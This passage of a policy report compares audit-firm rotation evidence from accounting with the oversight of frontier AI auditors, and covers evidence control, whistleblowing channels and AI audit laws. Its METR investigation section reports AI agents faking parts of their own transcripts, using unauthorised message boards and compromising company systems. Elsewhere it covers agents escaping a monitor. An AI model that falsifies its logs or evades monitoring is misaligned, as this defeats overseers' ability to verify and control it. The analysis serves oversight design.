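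If hopes of renewal made the earlier audits worse, then Italy's problem was the three-year contracts rather than the nine-year limit, and a single non-renewable term might have worked better. The Italian studies can't settle this, because audits would also improve as auditors learned about the client. Nor do the studies show what would happen without a limit, since every audit firm in the data had one.

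Cameran and colleagues found that outgoing audit firms in Italy did not reduce their effort or quality in the final year, although they charged 7% more than normal. This is some evidence against the concern that auditors will make less effort once they know they must leave. It doesn't show that the prospect of a successor made auditors more careful, because quality stayed the same.

A second group of Italian researchers, at Bocconi University in Milan, studied the stock market regulator's actions against auditors. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* reports that the regulator was more likely to caution audit firms in their first year with a company than in any other year. The obvious explanation is again that new auditors know less about the company. The researchers also thought that rotation improved a company's image with investors, who saw it as a more open way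 of auditing.

In a 2009 study of struggling Spanish companies between 1991 and 2000, Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues tested whether auditors were more willing to warn that a company might not survive while Spain's limit on their tenure was law than after its repeal. Such a warning can scare off lenders, so an auditor who fears losing the client has a strong reason to withhold it. The researchers found no evidence that the limit made warnings more likely, which suggests that a distant deadline did not make auditors bolder. Because no firm ever had to leave, the study can't show whether new auditors notice problems their predecessors missed or make mistakes because they don't know the company.

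Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett (2014) studied South Korea's rule requiring companies to change audit firms. They compared companies that had to change with companies that had long-standing auditors before the rule and companies that changed voluntarily after it. They found no significant difference in accrual quality. Companies that had to change paid higher audit fees than companies had paid before the rule, but lower fees than those that kept their auditor in the same years. Audit fees and hours also rose at companies that hadn't yet had to change, so the rule may have raised costs across the market, or something else may have raised them at the same time.

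Gipper and colleagues also examined 431 voluntary changes of audit firm in the United States. In the first year, the new firm charged about 15% less than is normal for a continuing audit and worked about 9% more hours. Inspectors were about 14 percentage points more likely to find faults in the new firm's audit. New firms also reported serious control weaknesses somewhat more often, possibly because they were looking at the company afresh. But these companies had chosen to switch or had lost their auditor, often after a bad year, so the figures can't show what a compulsory change would do to a healthy company.

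### The European Union's experience

Pettinicchio (2020) argued in *Empirical evidence* that it wasn't clear in advance whether the EU was right to add firm rotation to partner rotation in 2014. Rotating both could bring a new perspective more often and make the outgoing auditor more critical, but an auditor who must soon leave has less reason to learn about the client.

Researchers have had little time to study the EU's audit firm rotation rule, which has applied only since June 2016. A company that hired a new audit firm in 2017 reaches the basic ten-year limit in 2027, but it could keep the firm until 2037 in countries that allow 20 years after a tender. Studies up to 2026 have therefore had to rely mostly on audit firms that already had long tenures when the rule came in, or on countries such as Italy that had older rotation rules.

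The transition created a useful comparison. Audit firms that had served a company for at least 20 years by June 2014 could not renew the engagement after June 2020, while those with 11 to 19 years had until June 2023. Two similar companies, one with an auditor in its 19th year in June 2014 and the other in its 21st, could have had deadlines three years apart, and a study could compare them during that period. But many companies changed auditors early by choice, and the first deadline fell during the pandemic, when accounts were unusually hard to audit.

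Reviews of the older research agree that the case for firm rotation is unproven. A survey published by ICAS, the professional body for Scottish accountants, found the evidence inconclusive. Some studies suggested that rotation improves independence in appearance, but most research did not find a matching improvement in independence in fact. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) likewise reported that nobody had been able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs. This review appeared in a journal published by an institute of EY, one of the large audit firms that would lose long-standing clients under such a rule, although the independent studies it drew on suggest the same conclusion.

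### What firm rotation would have cost in the United States

In 2002, Congress ordered the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, to study firm rotation. The resulting report, *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), drew its estimates largely from surveys of audit firms and large companies. Nearly all the largest audit firms expected a new auditor's first year to cost over 20% more than later years, because the auditor would need time to learn about the client.

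Companies would have their own costs, such as running a tender and having staff explain the business to a new team. Including these, GAO estimated that a company's audit-related costs in the first year after a change could be 43% to 128% higher than if it had kept its auditor. At that rate, changing auditors every ten years would add roughly 4% to 13% to a company's average yearly audit-related costs.

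Most of the people who supplied these estimates opposed rotation, so they had a reason to guess high. The Italian and American data suggest that audit firms at first absorb part of the cost through discounts, though in Italy they recovered it later. IAS Plus' *GAO study on audit firm rotation* (2003) quotes GAO's conclusion that rotation "may not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence". GAO was fairly certain about the extra costs but found the benefits harder to predict, and it preferred to see first how well the other reforms of 2002 worked.

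### How the 2011 proposal ended

The PCAOB reopened the question in August 2011 with a concept release, a document that asks for comments before a regulator drafts any rule. Its inspectors had kept finding audits in which the auditor accepted management's claims without enough evidence, and its chairman, James Doty, thought the cause might be the relationship between auditors and the clients who pay them. The board asked whether audit firms should face a term limit, possibly of ten years or more.

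The board received more than 600 letters, and most of them opposed the idea. Companies and audit firms complained about the cost and the loss of knowledge. Directors objected that a fixed limit would stop them from keeping a good auditor. Critics could also cite the board's own document, in which it acknowledged that a preliminary analysis had found no correlation between an auditor's tenure and the number of faults inspectors reported.

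Congress also opposed mandatory rotation. In April 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies from any rotation rule the board might adopt. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to bar the board from requiring firm rotation at all. The Senate never passed that bill, but the vote showed how little support the proposal had. Doty said in February 2014 that the board was no longer working on term limits.

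The proposal failed partly because the industry lobbied against it and partly because its supporters couldn't show that it would work. Investors don't seem to have wanted it much either. Lauren Reid and Joseph Carcello found that share prices tended to fall on news that made the rule more likely and rise on news that made it less likely. Investors may have trusted long-serving auditors, or they may only have expected to pay for the change.

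### What carries over to AI auditors

No study appears to have measured rotation among AI auditors, and there is little to measure yet. METR's team moved into Anthropic only in October 2026, and no frontier developer has had to replace an auditor under a tenure limit. Anyone who sets a limit for AI auditors will have to rely on findings from accounting, some of which apply to AI better than others.

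The American result is probably the hardest to apply to AI evaluators. Gipper and colleagues suggest that audits didn't get worse over a five-year term partly because other pressures kept auditors honest. Inspectors check their work, investors can sue them, and they have to follow detailed standards on what to test. AI evaluators face less of each pressure, so they might become lenient sooner than American auditors do.

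Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that rotation in China helped most where the law was weak, and that it helped in places with many competing auditors. The law is also weak for AI auditing, but frontier AI has very few auditors, a condition that worked against rotation in China. We can't tell from these results which condition would matter more.

A new AI evaluator could know less about a developer than a new accountant knows about a client. An accountant who changes clients still applies the same standards and looks for the same kinds of document. An evaluator who moves to another developer may find different internal tools and a different way of monitoring agents, with no documentation for either. Large audit firms can spare a partner to shadow for a year, whereas an evaluator with six people at a developer may have nobody to spare. But much of the knowledge lost when an incumbent leaves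 would soon have gone out of date.

Accounting standards make two competent audits fairly similar, but two AI evaluators may run quite different tests. Replacing an evaluator may therefore do more harm in AI, because the new one knows less about the developer, but its fresh look may also be more valuable, because it could easily discover something that the first never looked for. A developer could get much of this benefit by hiring two evaluators at once, without replacing either.

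A successor can check an earlier evaluator's work only if it can be repeated. Last year's financial accounts don't change, but an AI developer may have retrained or withdrawn last year's model and changed its safeguards. An outgoing evaluator who knows this has little reason to worry that a successor will find mistakes. The prospect of a successor would make evaluators more careful only if developers kept copies of old models and the records the evaluators relied on.

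Keeping those copies would also allow a better experiment than accountants can run. A developer could give a new evaluator the same model its predecessor assessed, with the same access and number of days, before showing it the predecessor's report. If several developers did this, and the evaluators being replaced had served for different lengths of time, researchers could see whether long-serving teams missed more problems or found them but left them out of their reports. Researchers would need the old teams' working papers to distinguish missed problems from omitted ones.

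The shortage of qualified people is a much more serious obstacle to rotation than money, which is unlikely to prevent it. If a team of six cost $3 million a year, as in the earlier example, GAO's range would put the extra cost of a change at roughly $1.3 million to $3.8 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

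## When management controls the evidence

A developer that changes its auditor still holds all the evidence. Its managers control the logs, the unreleased models, the training records and the working hours of everyone the auditor wants to interview. They can often choose which version of a model the auditor tests, when the test happens and which questions are in scope. An auditor could therefore unintentionally mislead the directors, even if the auditor reports to an independent board committee and managers can't dismiss them.

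### One claim, followed to its source

Suppose a developer tells its auditor that a monitor watches every AI agent working inside the company and can stop any that misbehave. The auditor could ask for increasingly direct evidence for this claim.

| Evidence | What managers could leave out |
|---|---|
| A signed statement from the head of safety | A narrow definition of "inside the company" that excludes agents in training or testing |
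| The monitoring policy and a diagram of the system | Exceptions for particular teams |
| A demonstration in which the monitor catches a misbehaving agent | Parts of the company where nobody has installed the monitor |
| Some of the monitor's logs, which managers select | Weeks when the monitor failed |
| A random sample that the auditor draws from all the monitor's logs | Agents the monitor never saw |
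| The company's computing records, which the auditor compares with the logs | Computers missing from those records, such as rented ones |

Managers could leave most of these things out without lying, and may not know about some of them.

An auditor who randomly samples the monitor's logs, or even reads every line, could miss an agent that bypassed the monitor, because it would have left no entry there. This is a realistic worry, since a METR employee found in March that changing one setting hid an agent's traffic from part of Anthropic's monitoring.

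To find such agents, the auditor needs a list that doesn't come from the monitor. If agents used 10,000 hours of chip time last week and the monitored ones account for 9,200, the auditor can ask what used the other 800, though there may be an innocent explanation. Brundage and colleagues call this "compute accounting" and admit that it is technically hard, so auditors will probably have to trust the company's figures in less demanding audits. An auditor could also ask a cloud supplier directly what it rented to the developer, much as accountants ask a client's bank to confirm a balance.

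Even good sampling can't prove that a monitor covers every agent run. If the auditor draws 300 runs at random from the computing records and finds that the monitor covered them all, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of recorded runs. At a company with 100,000 runs a day, nearly 1,000 could still go unmonitored each day. She should report the 1% limit instead of endorsing the claim of complete coverage.

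Advance notice also lets managers change what the auditor sees. If they know on Friday that the auditor will visit a particular team on Monday, they can install the monitor over the weekend. The auditor would then confirm that the monitor was in place, although it had been there for only one day. The auditor could catch this by asking for the installation date, as long as the record of that date is reliable.

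### What each assurance level takes on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much an auditor has to believe without checking. The last column of the table below applies them to the monitoring claim.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Strongest likely conclusion about the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | The documents describe monitoring, with no glaring gaps |
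| AAL-2 | Months or longer | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The monitor covered the agents in the sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That the auditors' monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The monitor very probably covers all agents |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | The monitor covers all agents, even if the company has tried to hide some |

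The summary of *Frontier AI Auditing* calls AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but the main text describes AAL-3 as "(at least) very difficult" and only AAL-4 as infeasible. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year.

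AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits, the ones possible today, can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud. They therefore work best on companies that aren't trying to deceive the auditor. They are still useful, because a forgotten setting can do as much harm as a hidden one, but an AAL-1 report offers little reassurance to a customer who suspects the developer of lying.

At AAL-3, someone other than the auditee must pay for the audit, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted reports, so more access alone wouldn't raise an audit to that level. Accenture's work at Anthropic couldn't qualify while Anthropic pays for it, even if Accenture had access to every file.

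### When the company refuses

A company may refuse an auditor's request for computing records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an *adverse inference* if the company has no adequate justification, treating the refusal as evidence against it. They also want a fair way to settle disputes over access, since the company may have a good reason to refuse.

A company's refusal to give an auditor evidence is more informative when companies with no problem rarely refuse. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance of a gap in the monitoring. If companies with a gap refuse 60% of requests and companies without one refuse 15%, a refusal should raise the auditor's estimate to 50%. If both kinds refuse 60% of the time, perhaps because their lawyers always advise it, the estimate should stay at 20%.

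A consistent policy of adverse inference could make refusals more informative. It would give companies with nothing to hide a reason to find a safe way to show the records, such as letting one auditor read them on a company computer. Companies that still refused would then be more likely to have a problem.

The accounting standards that Brundage and colleagues cite as precedents are milder than this. If managers withhold evidence an accountant needs, the accountant normally qualifies the audit opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are false. An AI auditor could likewise write, "We could not confirm that the monitor covers all agents, because the company withheld its computing records." That would be the fairest response while a dispute is unresolved. If an independent mediator then rejects the company's reason, the auditor should tell readers to assume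 the monitoring has gaps.

Managers can also refuse a request for records by delaying. They might keep promising the records "next week" for two months, until the audit is due. A contract could prevent this by treating a request as refused if the records haven't arrived within, say, ten working days.

### Facebook's two orders

Facebook has had two versions of an outside privacy assessment, and the second relied much less on management's word. In 2012 the company settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years.

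The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy programme under a Federal Trade Commission order. It tested some of the controls, but its opinion was formally about management's own assertion that the programme complied with the order. For the two years to February 2017, it concluded that the controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users without their permission, but the public could not have known this from the assessment.

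In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order in three ways. One, according to the FTC, was failing to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. The assessor had been checking whether Facebook maintained such a programme. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which a court approved in April 2020, sets the new terms. No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management. The assessor must identify the documents, tests and interviews behind each finding and explain why they are sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts and hand over any relevant material that isn't legally privileged. If it confirms that an outside app developer has probably misused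 the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

Facebook chooses a candidate for assessor, but an independent committee of its board and an FTC official must both approve. To remove the assessor, Facebook needs a majority vote of the committee and, according to FTC guidance, the FTC's approval as well. The committee meets the assessor at least four times a year, partly without managers present. The FTC already had the power to approve the assessor under the 2012 order, so that power evidently wasn't enough by itself. The more important change was to the evidence the assessor must gather.

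The assessor must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request, even if they contain trade secrets. A regulator could so discover that an assessor had copied its conclusions from a manager's memo. If an AI auditor worked under the same rule, it couldn't rely mainly on the head of safety's word to certify the monitor.

The order still has weaknesses. The word "primarily" leaves room for argument. Facebook chooses and pays the assessor, and the order runs for 20 years without a tenure limit, so one firm could do every assessment. The public can't easily judge the results either. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a later assessment that became public only with parts blacked out.

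### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example of an AI auditor testing whether a company has handed over enough evidence. METR had publicly urged developers to allow independent investigations of such incidents. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July 2026, METR agreed with OpenAI on a much smaller one, initially of two days.

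*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms unusually fully. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had already disclosed. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's plans for fixing them.

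The investigators charged no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but used free computing credit that they valued at about $400,000. That is within the price range Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too.

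On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' message board, and on their second visit they used it to test the selection independently. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack. The investigators looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

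OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and most of the rest to a likely author. They concluded they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

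The extra evidence changed their findings. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot. But even an auditor who obtains raw logs without management's help has to ask whether the AI could have altered them.

The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI's statements for some points. The company attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. It also attested that nothing critical was missing from the days between 26 June and 6 July, for which they saw only one transcript, but they had no way to confirm this.

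OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. The investigators said that the redactions they hadn't marked were unimportant to their conclusions. More worryingly, they wrote that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stood by their main conclusions, but their account shows that an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to keep a company willing to cooperate.

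OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the larger set of transcripts, but it could have withheld them. If it had stopped after the first visit, the investigators could only have reported that their evidence was incomplete.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who will explain the records. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. By about five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

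Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, saying they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the early reports identified neither the information nor the organisation.

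The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak wrote that a manager had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

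OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three researchers had published. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't describe the breach.

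Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But the agreements don't show why the three lost their jobs. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for sharing secrets carelessly, even with an auditor, but it can also use a secrecy rule to punish someone for being too candid.

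Either way, staff may become wary of talking to auditors. The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the quality of those rules "a key early test". He also argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations proves little, because OpenAI would have expressed support even if it didn't mean it.

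### Protected channels for staff

An engineer who knows that the monitor misses one cluster could save the auditor weeks of searching. At the highest assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues therefore include protected whistleblowing channels among the safeguards against selective disclosure. They don't detail how a channel should work, but the events at OpenAI suggest some rules.

Employees should have written permission to answer an auditor's questions truthfully, including about confidential matters within the audit's scope. They should be able to contact the auditor outside the company's email and messaging systems, which managers may be able to search. This channel should be open to all employees, unlike Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI, which covers only approved employees.

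Routine interviews can help hide an auditor's source. If the auditor speaks privately with only one engineer and then asks about an unmonitored cluster, managers will know who talked. If she interviews 30 engineers every quarter, choosing most of them at random, managers will find it harder to tell. The protection is weaker if only two of the 30 knew about the cluster.

A company should also have to explain why it wants to dismiss someone who has recently dealt with the auditor before it does so. It could give its reasons in writing to the independent board committee, which would check them and tell the auditor in confidence whether they are sound. This would protect honest employees and help a company that has a good reason it can't publish. If OpenAI had followed such a procedure, and the dismissals weren't a response to contact with METR, its directors could at least have confirmed that.

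Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties, such as a reward for revealing that a company has hidden computing power from its auditors. A large reward could persuade someone to risk a well-paid job. It could also attract false reports, so the auditor should pay only after confirming the information independently. The money shouldn't come from the auditor's budget, because that would give her a reason to reject good tips.

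### What a new auditor has to believe

Rotation strengthens management's control of the evidence, at least for a while. A new auditor doesn't know which records exist, so she depends on managers to tell her. METR's investigators learned how incomplete their transcripts were only after checking them against the message board. A new team that received the same 285 transcripts, without METR's notes, might have treated them as complete.

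A new auditor needs her predecessor's working papers, and the most valuable page may be a list of requests that the company refused or never answered. Suppose managers tell her that they don't keep computing records for one cluster, which sounds reasonable on its own. If her predecessor had noted that managers cited security reasons when they refused to release those records two years earlier, the new auditor would know that the records had existed.

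A new auditor needs direct access to current data as well as her predecessor's working papers, which describe the past. If the old auditor could query the computing records without asking anyone, the new one should be able to do the same from her first day. Otherwise managers could use each change of auditor to renegotiate and narrow that access. The simplest protection is to write the access rights into the board committee's rules for the audit, so that they pass to whoever holds the job.

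AAL-3 creates a further difficulty because it requires a lead auditor who stays for several years. A tenure limit of one or two years would rule out AAL-3, while a five-year limit would probably leave enough time.

Staff channels should also stay open when the auditor changes. An engineer who trusted the old team may not trust the new one, and may have been partway through a complicated account when the team changed. If an independent body runs the channel instead of the audit firm, the same contact person can stay and, with the engineer's consent, introduce them to the new auditor.

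## What laws and bills require of AI auditors

Outside auditors currently work at frontier developers by agreement with the developers. A law can require a developer to hire an auditor every year and specify who qualifies. Illinois was the first American state to require such audits of frontier developers, but the first ones aren't due until 2028.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the California laws regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

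The U.S. House of Representatives' bill H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply nationally. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists its introduction and referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Neither New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, nor SB 53, California's earlier law on frontier AI, requires an audit. Both laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer that gave third parties very little work could probably comply by describing that limited role.

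The table compares the measures that set rules for auditors or evaluators. For Illinois and California, "none reported" means Latham & Watkins and Mondaq don't mention such a rule in their accounts of auditor independence.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessor | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Bill | Bill | Voluntary code |
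| Who must be audited | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers | Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks |
| Start | 2028 | Auditors must register from 2029 | A year after enactment | A year after a suitable assessor gets a licence | Already applies |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Whoever wants the audit | Developer | Developer | Developer chooses; silent on fees |
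| Banned financial ties | A financial interest of either side in the other; pay tied to results | Any interest likely to impair objectivity | Same as Illinois | Left to regulations | No detailed list |
| Limits on other services | None reported | Auditors can't assess their own earlier work | Silent | Left to regulations | Silent |
| Who receives the report | State officials and the public, with redactions | None reported | Federal officials and the public, with redactions | Commerce Department in full; the public with redactions | EU AI Office, through the developer |
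| Tenure limit or cooling-off period | None reported | No tenure limit reported; 12 months for a client's former staff | Silent | Silent, though regulations could add one | Silent |
| Who can punish a breach | State attorney general | State agency and attorney general | US attorney general, and state ones who opt in | The same, and the Commerce Department can revoke licences | European Commission, under the AI Act |

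None of these laws and bills is known to limit how long an auditor can serve the same developer, although the EU's Digital Services Act sets such a limit for auditors of large online platforms. Where these laws and bills require an audit, the developer chooses the auditor.

### Illinois

A large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit concerns the developer's frontier AI framework, its document on how it will handle catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and identify any material departures from the law.

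In Illinois, neither an AI developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly stops the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it may not stop the two from doing other business together. The international ethics code for accountants uses "financial interest" to mean shares, loans and similar holdings. If Illinois courts read the phrase that way, Accenture could audit Anthropic while earning money from bringing Claude to its own clients.

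The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the developer must also publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials receive only the redacted version, they can't easily tell whether the developer has hidden something they need to know.

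Carahsoft puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the state counted a skipped audit as a single violation, the first fine would be no more than what Brundage and colleagues estimate a decent (AAL-2) audit costs. Bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than the fine would.

The law also helps employees who know about a problem. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors. Employees can also call the attorney general's hotline. Both routes are useful, but an auditor would learn about the problem only if the developer or the attorney general's office passed it on.

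### California

California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors at the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit, which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations, which the state will recognise as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems.

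Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the client in the previous 12 months. After that year, an engineer could audit her own design, unless the ban on reviewing earlier work covers work done for a previous employer. Mondaq mentions no waiting period for auditors who want to join a client.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an auditor that returns to a developer after six years away would still have its old notes. According to CalMatters, the bill version of AB 1405 allowed the agency to investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

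Developers might buy an audit voluntarily if it protected them in court. Mondaq says that under one of the two laws, an audit can reduce a company's liability. An early version of SB 813 went much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The summary of the final law doesn't include it.

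Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up both laws. The agency must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The House bill sets different rules for two sizes of developer. A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

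Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework, with independence rules almost identical to those in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. For example, if a framework promises that a monitor will watch every AI agent inside the company, the yearly audit would check that it does, and the IVO would also assess whether the monitor can recognise an agent that is trying to deceive it.

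At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the response is adequate. Managers could still argue with the IVO over a draft, but they couldn't delay a finished report.

If an IVO decided that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would also have to report this within seven days. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the model. The White House Accord has no equivalent to either step.

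The yearly audit is weaker because the developer could restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. Restrictions on an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO would have to describe any important ones in its report. The bill is also inconsistent about whether the Commerce Department can read the full yearly report. One clause gives the department access to a redacted copy on request, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the department an unredacted copy. Congress should require the full copy, because officials can't judge whether a redaction is justified without reading the redacted text.

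An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment, for example to a biosecurity specialist. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, and the IVO would remain responsible for the result.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code agrees to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. It can skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is understandable when there are so few evaluators, but it means a shortage would reduce scrutiny without putting any developer in breach.

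The code covers evaluations of models, not audits of whole companies. The developer gives the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains why it chose those evaluators. The AI Office can then question the choice if the evaluators seem too friendly to the developer, but only after the developer has chosen them.

### California's proposals for 2027

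On 18 November 2026, California published the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Its recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills based on them from 7 December, but Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably be the one to sign those bills.

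The report recommends mandatory independent testing while developers train, build and deploy their models. Under its proposals, described in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that wasn't independent or expert enough. The report also recommends that the state consider having officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers to get more work.

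Assigning auditors to developers would remove much of that pressure, whereas licensing only allows auditors to be punished after they have given in to it and been caught. The pollution audits in Gujarat also support assignment, at least as part of a package of reforms. It is therefore a pity that the report proposes assignment more tentatively than licensing.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service, rather than to the auditors, so it wouldn't make them less dependent on developers. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a $1 million audit would raise $50,000. Because developers would pay more the more auditing they bought, the surcharge would slightly discourage them from buying more than the minimum. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same money without this drawback.

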